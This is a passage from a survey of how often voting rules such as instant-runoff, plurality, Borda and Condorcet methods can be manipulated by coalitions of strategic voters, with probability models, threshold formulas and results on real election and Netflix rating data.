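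If a coalition keeps its plan secret, other voters cannot respond, because they see its ballots only at the count. But a coalition of thousands usually needs a public appeal, which other voters will hear too. The definition of coalitional manipulation leaves out both secrecy and other voters' responses because it tests only whether the result of sincere voting is stable.

### Regret after a sincere vote

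Durand and colleagues defend the definition for a different reason. They argue that manipulability matters even if nobody manipulates, because sincere voters who learn of a missed opportunity may regret their ballots, question the winner's legitimacy and lose trust in the voting rule.

One example is the French presidential election of 2002, which used the two-round system. In the first round, Jacques Chirac on the right received 19.9% of the vote, Jean-Marie Le Pen on the far right 16.9% and Lionel Jospin on the left 16.2%. Thirteen other candidates shared the rest. Chirac then beat Le Pen in the second round with 82.2%.

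Durand reports that, according to some opinion polls at the time, Jospin would have won a second round against any opponent. Nobody can verify this for the whole electorate, so it remains an assumption, as does the sincerity of the first-round votes. If both assumptions hold, Jospin was the Condorcet winner and the election was coalitionally manipulable. The majority who preferred Jospin to Chirac could have elected Jospin outright in the first round. A much smaller group could also have elected him. Jospin finished 0.7 percentage points behind Le Pen, so he would have faced Chirac in the second round if slightly more than that share of the electorate had switched to him from minor candidates.

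Durand argues that manipulability was harmful here whichever candidate one considers the rightful winner. If the rightful winner was Chirac, because he won the sincere vote, more skilful opponents could have taken the victory from him. If it was Jospin, because a majority preferred him, electing him required many people to vote insincerely, and they did not know they needed to.

This argument avoids most of the objections about knowledge and coordination. Voters know far more after an election than before it, so it is reasonable to ask what they could have done with full information. How much they regret a missed chance is an empirical question, though, and Durand illustrates this regret but does not measure it. Regret is easy to imagine when the missed plan was as simple as voting for Jospin, but less likely when a coalition would have had to divide its ballots among several rankings in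 exact proportions.

### Whether strategic voting does harm

Veselova calls manipulation negative because it biases the result. Slinko and White expect some voters to ignore a call to vote strategically because they consider strategic voting unethical. Durand disagrees, and answers three charges against manipulation under the heading "Manipulation is good. Manipulability is bad."

One objection to manipulation is that it is cheating. Durand replies that economists who design rules for collective decisions normally expect people to act strategically, and try to find rules that give good results when they do. On this view, a strategic voter helps the electorate find an equilibrium. This reply will not persuade anyone who thinks voters ought to state their true preferences on the ballot.

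Another objection to manipulation is that it produces the wrong winner. Durand answers with Arrow's theorem, which shows that no method based on rankings can identify "the candidate the population prefers" while meeting a few natural requirements. In the running example, honest ballots elect A, B or C depending on the rule. But someone who accepts a particular rule can still think it should be applied to voters' real preferences.

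The remaining objection is that manipulation harms the community. When voters have complete rankings, replacing w with c benefits the supporters of c and hurts the outsiders, so the pairwise comparison shows how many people are on each side. Electing C instead of A in the running example pleases 60 voters and displeases 40. When the 49 R-voters bury L, they please 49 and displease 51. These counts don't measure how strongly anyone feels, but they show that manipulation can please a majority or displease one.

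Manipulation can even benefit every voter. In Durand's veto election, all 25 voters rank the 26 candidates from z down to a, but sincere voting elects b. If one voter votes against b instead of a, c wins. If another then votes against c, d wins. Each further voter who votes against the next letter improves the result by one place for all 25, until z wins.

In the same election, the winner can also depend on how many voters act together. Suppose a public figure asks everybody to vote against b. If between one and 24 voters comply, c wins. If all 25 comply, nobody votes against a, and a wins even though it is everyone's last choice.

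Durand therefore objects more to the situation that makes strategic voting necessary than to the people who vote strategically. In such a situation, an election becomes "a game of skill", a phrase Durand quotes from Charles Dodgson.

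## How often a voting rule is manipulable in theory

All the checks so far start from a known profile. Someone choosing a rule for future elections has no profile to check and needs to know how often the rule will be manipulable. The manipulability rate measures this. In a collection of elections, it is the share of profiles that are coalitionally manipulable under the rule. In theory, it is the probability that a profile drawn at random from a chosen probability model is coalitionally manipulable.

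### Two models without a favourite

Under Impartial Culture, the model behind the square-root threshold, each voter is equally likely to hold any ranking, independently of the others. Under Impartial Anonymous Culture, only the number of voters with each ranking matters, and every possible combination of these numbers is equally likely.

The choice of model can change the rate considerably. Take a plurality election with three voters, candidates A, B and C, and alphabetical tie-breaking. If two voters share a favourite, that candidate wins and nobody can get a result they prefer by voting differently. If all three have different favourites, A wins the tie. The election is then manipulable if the B-voter prefers C to A or the C-voter prefers B to A, which is true for three of the four possible combinations of their rankings.

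- **Impartial Culture:** There are 6³ = 216 equally likely profiles. In 48 of them the voters have three different favourites, and 36 of those are manipulable. The rate is 36/216, or 16.7%.
- **Impartial Anonymous Culture:** There are 56 equally likely divisions of three voters among six rankings. Eight have three different favourites, and six of those are manipulable. The rate is 6/56, or 10.7%.

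Three voters can hold three given rankings, one each, in six ways, so Impartial Culture makes that split six times as likely as all three voters holding one particular ranking. Impartial Anonymous Culture makes these two outcomes equally likely, so lopsided electorates are more common and voters are more likely to agree. With three candidates, two voters share a ranking with probability 2/7 under this model, compared with 1/6 under Impartial Culture.

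The difference grows with the electorate. In a large three-candidate election under Impartial Culture, each candidate gets very close to a third of the first-place votes. Under the anonymous model, a candidate's share still averages a third but has a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points, so clear leads are common.

### Exact rates with three candidates

Lepelley and Mbih (1994), in *The vulnerability of four social choice functions to coalitional manipulation of preferences*, derived exact formulas for how often a coalition can manipulate four voting rules with three candidates under the anonymous model. The rules were plurality, veto, the two-round system, and a version of the two-round system in which the two candidates with the fewest votes against them advance to the second round. The ordinary two-round system was the least vulnerable.

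In *Probability Calculations Under the IAC Hypothesis*, Wilson and Pritchard use a later, geometric method. They describe a large electorate by the share of voters holding each of the six possible rankings. These shares add up to 1, so the possible electorates form a five-dimensional solid. Under the anonymous model, all points in this solid are equally likely, and the manipulability rate is the fraction of its volume that manipulable profiles occupy.

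Under plurality, a challenger can win when the challenger's supporters outnumber the voters who rank the winner first. For each challenger, this condition cuts off part of the solid along a flat surface, and standard software can compute the volumes. Diss and Tsvelikhovskiy add the 24.65% of elections in which the runner-up's supporters can succeed to the 15.63% in which the last-placed candidate's supporters can. Subtracting the 11.11% in which both groups can succeed leaves 29.17%.

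The limits for large electorates are:

| Voting rule | Manipulability rate with three candidates |
| --- | --- |
| Two-round system and instant-runoff voting | about 11% |
| Plurality | 7/24, or 29.17% |
| Borda | 132,953/264,600, or 50.25% |
| Veto | 14/27, or 51.85% |

For Borda's rule, older methods had given only an estimate of 0.5025. Wilson and Pritchard found the exact limiting fraction by computing volumes. An exact formula for every finite electorate would be much more complicated, because its coefficients can depend on the remainder when the number of voters is divided by 2,520. For plurality, the coefficients depend on the remainder after division by 12. The treatment of ties also affects the finite formulas, but not the limits.

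In *Voting Rules, Manipulability and Social Homogeneity*, Lepelley and Valognes (2003) extended the comparison to eight rules and several assumptions about how voters' preferences are distributed. According to Durand, instant-runoff voting is consistently more resistant to manipulation than the other rules in the three-candidate studies.

The solid has 23 dimensions with four candidates and 119 with five. In 2020, Diss and Tsvelikhovskiy considered exact volumes impossible to compute for five or more candidates, but *The Strategy of Single Transferable Vote* (Carrasco, McLennan and colleagues, 2025) cites software that has since computed them for five. Diss and Tsvelikhovskiy instead drew random electorates, eight million for four candidates and 800,000 for five, and counted how many were manipulable. The four-candidate figure for plurality below is exact, and they cite it from other researchers.

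| Candidates | Plurality | Borda | Veto |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 29.17% | 50.25% | 51.85% |
| 4 | 87.28% | 95.65% | 87.13% |
| 5 | 99.51% | 99.76% | 97.15% |

Diss and Tsvelikhovskiy conclude that veto goes from the worst of the three rules to the best as candidates are added. Veto does have the lowest manipulability rate with five candidates. With four, its rate is only 0.15 percentage points below plurality's, and their simulation of plurality was off by 0.10 points from the exact value, so it is better to treat the two rules as tied.

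The steep rise in all three columns comes partly from the model. With five candidates there are 120 rankings, and their random shares largely average out. A candidate's share of first places has a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of less than four points, while about half the voters prefer a typical challenger to the winner. Under plurality, a winner with 25% of the vote has little chance against a coalition of that size. The anonymous model therefore behaves increasingly like Impartial Culture as the number of candidates grows.

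### Why Impartial Culture separates rules poorly

Under Impartial Culture, almost every large election is nearly a tie. Pritchard and Wilson point out that this makes the model unrealistic but useful for studying manipulation, which is easiest when margins are narrow. But the model is often too severe for comparing rules.

Plurality is the simplest case. In a large electorate with m candidates, the winner gets about 1/m of the first-place votes, and about half the voters prefer any given challenger to the winner. With three or more candidates, half is more than 1/m, so if those voters all vote for the challenger, the challenger almost always wins.

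Maximin does no better. Suppose there are three candidates, and all the supporters of c rank c first and w last. Candidate c still gets about half the votes against w. But w drops to about a third of the votes against the remaining candidate, e, and e gets about a third against c. The worst scores are about 1/2 for c and 1/3 for each of the others, so c wins.

Kim and Roush (1996), in *Statistical Manipulatability of Social Choice Functions*, studied what share of profiles stays immune to manipulation as the number of voters grows. According to de Panafieu and colleagues, they proved that the manipulability rate tends to 1 for maximin, for every scoring rule except veto, and for Coombs' rule with three candidates. Plurality and Borda's rule therefore have the same limit, and ranking them under this model requires also considering how many manipulators each rule needs.

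Kim and Roush found two exceptions, veto and a rule now named after them. The Kim–Roush rule eliminates every candidate with more votes against than the average, recounts the ballots, and repeats until one candidate remains.

The two-round system is an exception only when there are three candidates. Lepelley and Valognes showed in 1999 that its limit is below 1 in that case, and de Panafieu and colleagues proved in May 2026 that the limit is 1 with four or more. In their proof, they look for a way to divide the supporters of c, who make up about half the electorate, so that a fraction α vote for c and the rest vote for a weaker finalist, d.

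1. For d to overtake w in the first round, d needs more than 1/m of the votes. Outsiders provide 1/(2m) and the coalition provides (1−α)/2, so α must be below (m−1)/m.
2. For c to beat d in the final, c needs more than half the votes. The coalition provides α/2 and outsiders provide 1/6, so α must be above 2/3.

With four candidates, any α between 2/3 and 3/4 works. With three, no α works, because it would have to be both above and below 2/3. The expected shares then put the coalition exactly on the boundary, so whether it can succeed depends on chance differences between the candidates.

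Under Impartial Culture, the probability that a coalition can manipulate instant-runoff voting tends to a limit below 1 as the number of voters grows, for every number of candidates. De Panafieu and colleagues derived these limits from their result that, in almost all large elections, the rule is immune to manipulation exactly when there is a super Condorcet winner.

| Candidates | Limit for instant-runoff voting |
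| --- | --- |
| 3 | 16.9% |
| 4 | 34.7% |
| 5 | 49.9% |
| 6 | 62.2% |
| 8 | 78.5% |
| 10 | 88.0% |
| 14 | 96.2% |

For three candidates, one can check the figure by hand. A candidate w is a super Condorcet winner if w beats both opponents and has more than a third of the first places. In a large electorate, w's deviations from the average in these three counts follow a joint normal distribution. The two pairwise counts have a correlation of 1/3 with each other and 1/√2 with the count of first places. The probability that all three deviations are positive is

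1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(4π) ≈ 0.277.

Only one candidate can be a super Condorcet winner, so the probability that there is one is 3 × 0.277, or 0.831. The remaining 0.169 is the manipulability rate. With m candidates there are 2ᵐ⁻¹ − 1 conditions instead of three, or 8,191 for fourteen candidates, and the integral has to be evaluated numerically.

The limit approaches 1 as the number of candidates grows, so even instant-runoff voting offers little protection against manipulation when a perfectly balanced electorate has many candidates to rank. De Panafieu and colleagues leave open whether any rule that treats all voters and all candidates alike has a lower limit.

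### Adding a favourite

The Perturbed Culture adds one parameter to Impartial Culture, θ, which Durand calls the concentration parameter. With the candidates numbered 1 to m, each voter independently has the reference ranking 1>2>…>m with probability θ, and a uniformly random ranking with probability 1−θ. Setting θ to 0 gives Impartial Culture, and setting it to 1 makes the electorate unanimous.

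Williamson and Sargent introduced the Perturbed Culture in 1967 to study majority cycles. Under Impartial Culture, the probability that there is no Condorcet winner stays above zero however large the electorate is. Under the Perturbed Culture, the expected share of voters who prefer candidate 1 to any given opponent is (1+θ)/2, which is more than half whenever θ is above 0, so the probability of having no Condorcet winner tends to 0 as the electorate grows. Durand notes that this fits real elections better, where Condorcet winners are very common.

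The plurality threshold follows from comparing two shares of the electorate.

1. **Votes for candidate 1.** All the reference voters put candidate 1 first, and so does one in m of the others. Candidate 1 therefore expects a share of θ + (1−θ)/m.
2. **Supporters of a challenger c.** No reference voter prefers c to candidate 1, but half of the others do. The supporters make up (1−θ)/2 of the electorate.
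3. **The condition for success.** If all the supporters vote for c, they win when (1−θ)/2 > θ + (1−θ)/m.
4. **Solving for θ.** Multiplying by 2m gives m(1−θ) > 2mθ + 2(1−θ). Collecting the terms in θ on one side gives m−2 > (3m−2)θ.

Manipulation therefore succeeds when

θ < (m−2)/(3m−2).

With five candidates, the threshold is 3/13, or about 0.231. At θ = 0.20, candidate 1's expected vote share is 36% and each challenger has the support of 40% of the electorate, so a coalition can win. At θ = 0.25, candidate 1's expected share is 40% and each challenger has the support of 37.5%, which is not enough.

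### Why the change is abrupt

These are expected shares, and real counts fluctuate around them. In a small electorate, chance can make a manipulation possible above the threshold or impossible below it. Consider plurality with five candidates and θ = 0.25, where a challenger's supporters are expected to fall short by 2.5% of the electorate:

| Voters | Expected shortfall | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
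| 1,000 | 25 | 28 |
| 10,000 | 250 | 88 |
| 100,000 | 2,500 | 278 |

With 1,000 voters, chance can easily make up the shortfall. With 100,000, the shortfall is about nine standard deviations, so a manipulable election is practically impossible. As the electorate grows, the manipulability rate tends to 0 at every θ above the threshold and, by the same reasoning, to 1 at every θ below it. Durand calls this a phase transition, by analogy with iron abruptly losing its magnetism at a certain temperature.

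For a finite electorate, the rate falls smoothly as θ increases, and the curve gets steeper as voters are added. On both sides of the threshold, Durand proved that the rate approaches its limit exponentially fast. The proof bounds the probability that any ranking's actual share differs from its expected share by ε or more, which is at most

2·m!·e^(−2ε²n).

The proof can use an ε proportional to the distance between θ and the threshold. If that distance doubles, the bound has the same exponent with a quarter as many voters.

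Not every rule has such a threshold. Durand gives the example of a rule that uses plurality when the number of voters is even and the two-round system when it is odd. With five candidates and θ = 0.15, as the number of voters grows, the rule's manipulability rate tends to 1 when that number is even and to 0 when it is odd.

### Instant-runoff voting and the two-round system

The threshold for instant-runoff voting is 0, whatever the number of candidates. Among any k candidates that include candidate 1, candidate 1's expected share of the first places is

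θ + (1−θ)/k.

If θ is above 0, this is more than 1/k, so candidate 1 is a super Condorcet winner, whom no coalition can defeat under this rule.

Even a slight common preference therefore makes the rate tend to 0 as the number of voters grows. With five candidates, the limit is about 50% when θ is exactly 0, but 0 when θ is 0.01. The electorate may have to be very large before the rate gets close to this limit. At θ = 0.01, candidate 1's expected share in each pairwise comparison is 50.5%, and with 10,000 voters the standard deviation of that share is half a percentage point. The expected lead over 50% is then no larger than one standard deviation, so many such elections would still be manipulable. With a million voters, the lead is ten times the standard deviation.

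Under the two-round system, the coalition has more room. It has to lift both the challenger c and another candidate, d, above candidate 1 in the first round. No outsider votes for c, and outsiders give d a share of (1−θ)/(2m). The supporters therefore need to provide

[θ + (1−θ)/m] + [θ + (1−θ)/m − (1−θ)/(2m)],

where the first bracket is for c and the second for d. They have (1−θ)/2 to give, which is enough when θ is below (m−3)/(5m−3). That is 0 with three candidates and 1/11 with five. If the supporters divide their votes correctly, c then also wins the final.

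### The thresholds compared

In July 2026, Durand determined the thresholds of nearly all the standard rules that use rankings. A low threshold is good because a small advantage for the leading candidate is enough to protect a large election from manipulation. The table lists the rules in order of their thresholds for five candidates.

| Voting rule | m candidates | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
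| Instant-runoff voting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-round system | (m−3)/(5m−3) | 0 | 1/11 = 0.091 | 0.149 |
| Maximin family | 1/7 | 0.143 | 1/7 = 0.143 | 0.143 |
| Baldwin family | (m−2)/(4m−5) | 0.143 | 1/5 = 0.200 | 0.229 |
| Plurality | (m−2)/(3m−2) | 0.143 | 3/13 = 0.231 | 0.286 |
| Black family | 1/4 | 0.250 | 1/4 = 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Coombs | (m−1)/(3m−1) | 0.250 | 2/7 = 0.286 | 0.310 |
| Bucklin | (m−2)/(2m−2) | 0.250 | 3/8 = 0.375 | 0.444 |
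| Borda | (m−2)/(m+1) | 0.250 | 1/2 = 0.500 | 0.727 |
| Kim–Roush | (m−2)/m | 0.333 | 3/5 = 0.600 | 0.800 |
| Veto | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The maximin family also contains ranked pairs, Schulze's rule and Young's rule. The Baldwin family contains Nanson's, Kemeny's and Dodgson's rules. The Black family contains Copeland's rule and Slater's rule, which elects the candidate at the top of the ranking that contradicts the fewest majority results. The formula for the Black family holds for Slater's rule with four or more candidates and for Copeland's with five or more. With fewer candidates, their thresholds can be anywhere from 0 to 1/4, depending on the tie-break.

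At θ = 0.15 with five candidates, a large election is almost certainly immune under instant-runoff voting, the two-round system and the maximin family, and almost certainly manipulable under all the other rules in the table. At θ = 0.30, only Bucklin's rule, Borda's rule, Kim–Roush and veto are still manipulable.

The thresholds of the three families come from the strengthened kinds of Condorcet winner described earlier. For any two rivals, the share of voters who prefer candidate 1 to both is θ + (1−θ)/3. Candidate 1 is pair-safe when this share exceeds a challenger's support, (1−θ)/2, that is, when θ > 1/7, and resistant when it exceeds one half, that is, when θ > 1/4. For a set-safe winner, the lead over one challenger, θ/2, must exceed the sum of m−2 possible shortfalls of (1−4θ)/6 each, which gives the Baldwin family's formula.

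Borda's rule does badly because the reference voters put candidate 2 only one point behind candidate 1. Each supporter of candidate 2 can create a gap of m−1 points in the other direction by ranking candidate 2 first and candidate 1 last. Random voters who prefer candidate 1 to candidate 2 favour candidate 1 by only (m+1)/3 points on average. The coalition wins if

(1−θ)(m−2)/3 > θ,

which is the condition in the table. With five candidates and θ = 0.45, candidate 1 is the favourite of 56% of the voters and Borda's rule is still manipulable. A rule that always elects a majority's favourite would be immune.

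How the rules rank depends on the number of candidates. With three, many rules tie. Instant-runoff voting and the two-round system both have a threshold of 0, and plurality is as good as the maximin and Baldwin families. With four or more candidates, plurality is worse than both families. With six, it is no longer better than the Black family but equal to it, and with seven or more it is worse. The two-round system is better than the maximin family with up to eight candidates, equal to it with nine, and worse with ten or more.

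Plurality gets worse with more candidates because each one takes some of candidate 1's first places among the random voters, while half of those voters still prefer any given challenger to candidate 1. For the maximin and Black families, the threshold depends only on comparisons among candidate 1, the challenger and one other candidate, so adding candidates does not change it. As the number of candidates grows, the thresholds approach 1/5 for the two-round system, 1/4 for the Baldwin family, 1/3 for plurality and Coombs' rule, 1/2 for Bucklin's rule, and 1 for Borda's rule and Kim–Roush.

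### Limits of the Perturbed Culture

Durand does not present the model as realistic. It treats all rankings other than the reference ranking as equally likely, so it cannot reproduce an electorate with two large opposing camps. In the running example, 40 voters rank A>B>C and 35 rank C>B>A. If A>B>C were the reference ranking, the model would make C>B>A no more likely than any of the remaining rankings.

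This also removes most disagreements between the rules. In a large electorate with θ above 0, candidate 1 wins the sincere vote under plurality, instant-runoff voting, Borda's rule and every Condorcet rule. The thresholds therefore measure how well each rule resists manipulation when these rules agree on the sincere winner. They don't measure it in elections like the running example, where plurality elects a candidate whom 60% of the voters rank last.

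Veto's threshold of 1 depends on a detail of the model. The reference ranking gives candidate m extra last places, but candidates 1 to m−1 all expect the same number of votes against them, so the winner among them leads only by chance. A coalition can then move a few of its votes against candidate m to the winner, and candidate m will still have far too many votes against it to win. Veto is therefore almost always manipulable in large electorates for any θ strictly between 0 and 1. At θ = 0, candidate m has no such surplus, and about half of all large three-candidate elections are immune. The threshold is little evidence of how manipulable veto is in electorates where the leading candidate also has fewer last places than the others.

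Bucklin's rule has a similar problem because it counts second and lower places as well as first places, and the reference ranking favours candidate 2 in second place, candidate 3 in third, and so on. Durand suggests that the Mallows model may suit such rules better. In that model, a ranking becomes less likely the more pairwise comparisons it reverses from the reference ranking, so candidate 1 has an advantage in the lower places too. Durand's preliminary analysis indicates that the main result for instant-runoff voting also holds in the Mallows model.

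The thresholds do not cover approval voting, range voting or other rules with rated ballots, because the Perturbed Culture produces only rankings. A ranking does not determine how many candidates a voter approves or what grades the voter gives them. Comparing these rules with ranked ones would require further assumptions about the strength of voters' preferences.

The theorems also don't cover the case where θ is exactly at the threshold. The coalition's expected strength then equals the strength it needs, so a larger electorate doesn't make either success or failure nearly certain. In Durand's simulations of plurality and the two-round system, the rate at the threshold seems to approach a value strictly between 0 and 1, which is higher when there are more candidates. Nobody has proved this for plurality. For instant-runoff voting, the threshold is Impartial Culture itself, so the rates at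 the threshold are the limits that de Panafieu and colleagues calculated, from 16.9% with three candidates to 96.2% with fourteen.

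## How often real elections are manipulable

If voters in American instant-runoff elections cast sincere ballots, about 96% of those elections were immune to coalitional manipulation. Most other rules are manipulable far more often when applied to the same ballots, in roughly the order predicted by their thresholds in the Perturbed Culture. The best evidence comes from two large collections of preferences, first analysed in 2023, which Durand reanalysed with better algorithms in July 2026.

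### Turning ballots and ratings into profiles

FairVote, an American voting-reform organisation, has collected the ballots of 172 instant-runoff elections for posts such as mayor, sheriff and school director. The FairVote dataset contains 162 of these elections, each with between 1,560 and 299,107 voters. It omits the ten with more than 11 candidates because they would take too long to analyse.

The second dataset comes from about 100 million ratings of 17,770 films by 480,189 Netflix users, on a scale of one to five stars. To build a profile, a program starts with the film that has the most ratings and adds films one at a time, each time choosing the film that leaves the most users who have rated every film in the profile. The films are the candidates, and the users who rated all of them are the voters. The program then removes those films and starts again, stopping when a profile would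 have fewer than 1,000 voters. This produced 2,243 profiles with 3 to 11 candidates. Netflix used the ratings to recommend films, so users had a reason to rate honestly.

Neither source provides complete rankings without ties. A FairVote ballot typically has room for only three names, and a Netflix user may give several films the same number of stars. The program therefore adds a tiny random number to each score, which keeps every preference the voter stated and puts tied or unranked candidates in random order. A single random order could by chance make an election manipulable or immune, so the analysis uses 62 versions of each FairVote election (10,044 profiles in total) and five of each Netflix profile (11,215 in total).

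Repeating the random completion keeps the error it introduces to about one percentage point or less, but the resulting 10,044 elections are not independent, because they come from only 162. If 4% of such elections are manipulable, the share in a sample of 162 still varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points.

SVVAMP does not always determine whether a profile is manipulable. Durand's charts show the proven manipulable share as a solid bar and the undecided share as a thin line above it. In July 2026, few profiles were undecided. Among profiles with at least five candidates, the largest undecided shares were about 5% for Dodgson's rule in both datasets and 4% for Copeland's rule in the FairVote data.

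### Instant-runoff voting in the two datasets

| Share of profiles | FairVote | Netflix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A Condorcet winner exists | 99.98% | 99.30% |
| More than half the voters share a favourite | 37% | 5% |
| A resistant Condorcet winner exists | 41% | 7% |
| A super Condorcet winner exists | 96.20% | 94.05% |
| Instant-runoff voting is immune | 96.30% | 95.87% |

An election with a super Condorcet winner is immune to coalitional manipulation under instant-runoff voting. Durand (2025) found such a winner in over 99% of the immune FairVote profiles and 98% of the immune Netflix profiles, so this condition accounts for nearly all of the rule's resistance to manipulation.

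Super Condorcet winners are common because a candidate only has to do better than average to be one, and a modest general advantage is usually enough.

More than half the voters share a favourite in 37% of the FairVote elections but only 5% of the Netflix profiles. When they do, no coalition can succeed under plurality, instant-runoff voting or any Condorcet rule, which makes the FairVote elections easier to protect. Yet instant-runoff voting is immune almost as often in the Netflix profiles, so how often it is immune in the FairVote elections does not depend on their majority favourites.

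About six of the 162 FairVote elections (3.7%) were manipulable. Even if all ten elections with more than 11 candidates were also manipulable, the rate for the full 172 would be about 9%.

### How the other rules compare

In the 2023 results, instant-runoff voting and six close variants, including the exhaustive ballot and Condorcet-IRV, were less manipulable than every other rule in both datasets. Their manipulability rates were within three percentage points of one another. The two-round system came next, partly because about a third of the profiles have only three candidates, in which case it is equivalent to the exhaustive ballot. Maximin and Schulze's rule followed, and then plurality. Bucklin's rule, Kim–Roush, veto and Borda's rule were all more manipulable than plurality.

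Since a resistant Condorcet winner protects every Condorcet rule, such a rule can be manipulable in at most 59% of the FairVote profiles and 93% of the Netflix profiles. Black's rule came close to both limits. Approval voting, range voting, Coombs' rule and STAR exceeded both, so in these data they were more manipulable than even the worst possible Condorcet rule. (STAR adds up voters' grades and then elects whichever of the two top-scoring candidates more voters graded higher.)

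The rules also differ in how many losing candidates a coalition could elect. In Netflix profiles with 11 candidates, coalitions could elect an average of only 0.3 of the ten losing candidates under instant-runoff voting, about five under Schulze's rule, about eight under Borda's rule, and almost all ten under plurality or approval voting. Under the two-round system, the average was almost zero with three candidates but about eight with 11, so the system's good overall position is a poor guide to elections with many candidates.

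### Where the thresholds predict the order

The July 2026 study tested whether the thresholds from the Perturbed Culture predict the order of the rules in real data. Rules with the same threshold had similar rates. In profiles with at least five candidates, the proven rates differed by less than half a percentage point within the maximin family and within the Baldwin family. The three rules in the Black family were within one point of each other in the Netflix data and within one to four points in the FairVote data, depending on the undecided cases.

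The maximin family's rates also closely matched the share of profiles without a pair-safe Condorcet winner, but Viennot's rule suggests that this condition is not the whole explanation. Viennot's rule repeatedly takes the two candidates with the fewest first places and eliminates the one who loses their pairwise contest. A pair-safe winner does not guarantee immunity under this rule, yet the rule has the same threshold as maximin, 1/7, and very similar rates in both datasets.

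The theory also predicted much of how manipulability changes as the number of candidates grows. In the Netflix data, the maximin family, the Baldwin family and plurality are manipulable at about the same rate with three candidates. With more candidates, the maximin family is the least manipulable of the three and plurality the most. The two-round system becomes more manipulable than the maximin family between seven and eight candidates, slightly before the nine the theory predicted. The rate for instant-runoff voting stays below 12% throughout.

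The predictions fail for four rules:

- **Coombs' rule** is more manipulable than predicted, whatever the number of candidates.
- **Bucklin's rule** does worse than predicted with three candidates and better with more.
- **Veto and Kim–Roush** have almost identical rates, although their thresholds with five candidates are 1 and 0.6. With few candidates, both are also less manipulable than predicted.

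Durand suggests that the model's unrealistic treatment of last and middle places causes these errors, but has not shown that another model would remove them.

The remaining ranked rules follow the order predicted for five candidates in both datasets, although their rates are much lower in the FairVote data. A threshold therefore helps in choosing between rules but does not give a rate. For instant-runoff voting, the theory predicts a rate that tends to 0 in large electorates with any common preference, but the observed rate is about 4%.

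### A conference prize with 57 voters

In 2012, participants at Algotel, a French-language conference on telecommunications algorithms, chose the best of five papers by grading each from 0 to 10. Durand helped organise the vote and published its pairwise results. The figures below average many versions of the 57 ballots with ties broken at random, so they include fractions of a vote.

| Paper | First places | Voters who prefer it to A |
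| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 16.5 | n/a |
| B | 14.7 | 21.5 |
| C | 9.8 | 21.0 |
| D | 10.3 | 20.5 |
| E | 5.7 | 18.0 |

Paper A is the Condorcet winner in every version. It usually wins under plurality, but each of the other four papers has more supporters than A has first places. B would win with 17 votes, only two or three more than it already has. Even E, which has fewer than six first places, could win if about 11 of the 12 supporters who rank another paper first voted for E instead.

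B wins the sincere plurality vote in 18% of the versions, although about 35 of the 57 voters prefer A to B. In those versions, the pairwise check immediately shows that the vote is manipulable in favour of A. Only a few of A's supporters would have to change their ballots, because A and B have nearly the same number of first places.

The two-round system elects A in nearly every version and is manipulable in 30% of them. A coalition must put its own paper and another one ahead of A in the first round, which takes more than 33 first places between them. C has 21 supporters, so a coalition for C needs another paper that already has more than 12 first places from voters who prefer A to C. Only B does, by a small margin, so the coalition's success can depend on how the ties were broken.

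Instant-runoff voting is manipulable in less than 1% of the versions. Approval and range voting are manipulable in favour of each of the four losing papers in every version.

The vote also shows how much more a strategic ballot can count than a sincere one. Under plurality, 17 supporters of E could outweigh the 39 voters who prefer A, a ratio of about 2.3 sincere voters to each coalition member. A profile's "power index" is the highest such ratio for any challenger, using the smallest coalition that could succeed. Across the FairVote and Netflix data, the average index is between 1.00 and 1.15 for instant-runoff voting and its variants. It is higher for every other rule, reaching 5.93 for STAR in the Netflix data.

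### Earlier comparisons

Instant-runoff voting was also the least manipulable rule in older studies. Durand's evidence for its resistance includes a 1984 study by Chamberlin, Cohen and Coombs of five American Psychological Association presidential elections. According to Green-Armytage, Tideman compared seven rules in 2006 using 87 elections. From least to most manipulable, they were instant-runoff voting, maximin, the two-round system, plurality, Borda's rule, range voting and approval voting.

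In 2015 Durand tested 168 sets of votes, each with 3 to 14 candidates and between 10 and nearly 300,000 voters. The sets included elections in Glasgow and San Francisco, votes in the Debian software project, ratings of comics and a 1976 wine tasting. Instant-runoff voting was manipulable in 9% of cases, the two-round system in 37%, maximin in 56–58% and veto in 96%.

These averages weight every vote equally, whether people were voting for a mayor or a wine. They are also not independent of Tideman's results, because 75 of the 168 votes came from a collection that Tideman donated. Comparing the rules within each vote is more informative because it does not depend on the weights. No rule outside the instant-runoff family had a lower rate than instant-runoff voting in any of the 168 votes.

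If supporters can use only trivial ballots, the share of elections that are manipulable falls from 37% to 8% for the two-round system, from 96% to 17% for veto, and from 9% to 5% for instant-runoff voting. It stays near or above 90% for approval voting, range voting, Borda's rule and Coombs' rule. The difference between the two-round system and instant-runoff voting is therefore much smaller if voters can't divide their ballots according to a plan.

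Surveys provide far more elections, although nobody voted in them. In 2013 Green-Armytage used the American National Election Studies, in which people rate politicians from 0 to 100. He treated every set of three to six politicians from a presidential election year as an imaginary election, which gave 931 elections with three candidates and more than 1,500 each with four, five and six. Instant-runoff voting and the two-round system were seldom manipulable, maximin and plurality more often, and approval, Borda, range and Coombs most often.

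In 2015, Green-Armytage and colleagues applied the same method to 610 German surveys from 1977 to 2008, which produced 126,637 three-candidate elections. The table compares their results with the three-candidate thresholds from the previous section.

| Voting rule | Manipulable German elections | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instant-runoff voting | 2.0% | 0 |
| Maximin | 15.4% | 0.143 |
| Baldwin | 15.6% | 0.143 |
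| Plurality | 22.5% | 0.143 |
| Black | 23.1% | 0.250 |
| Coombs | 34.3% | 0.250 |
| Borda | 37.7% | 0.250 |
| Veto | 44.9% | 1 |

In these elections, which were not used to develop the theory, a rule with a lower threshold is always manipulable less often than one with a higher threshold. But rules with equal thresholds can differ considerably. The share of manipulable elections is 15 percentage points higher under Borda's rule than under Black's, and seven points higher under plurality than under maximin.

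Counting elections overstates how much evidence such studies contain. A survey of opinions on 11 politicians yields 165 three-candidate elections, all drawn from the same politicians and largely the same respondents. The agreement between the American and German surveys is more convincing. Their results had a correlation of 0.99 across all 54 rules that Green-Armytage and colleagues tested.

### The incentive for one voter

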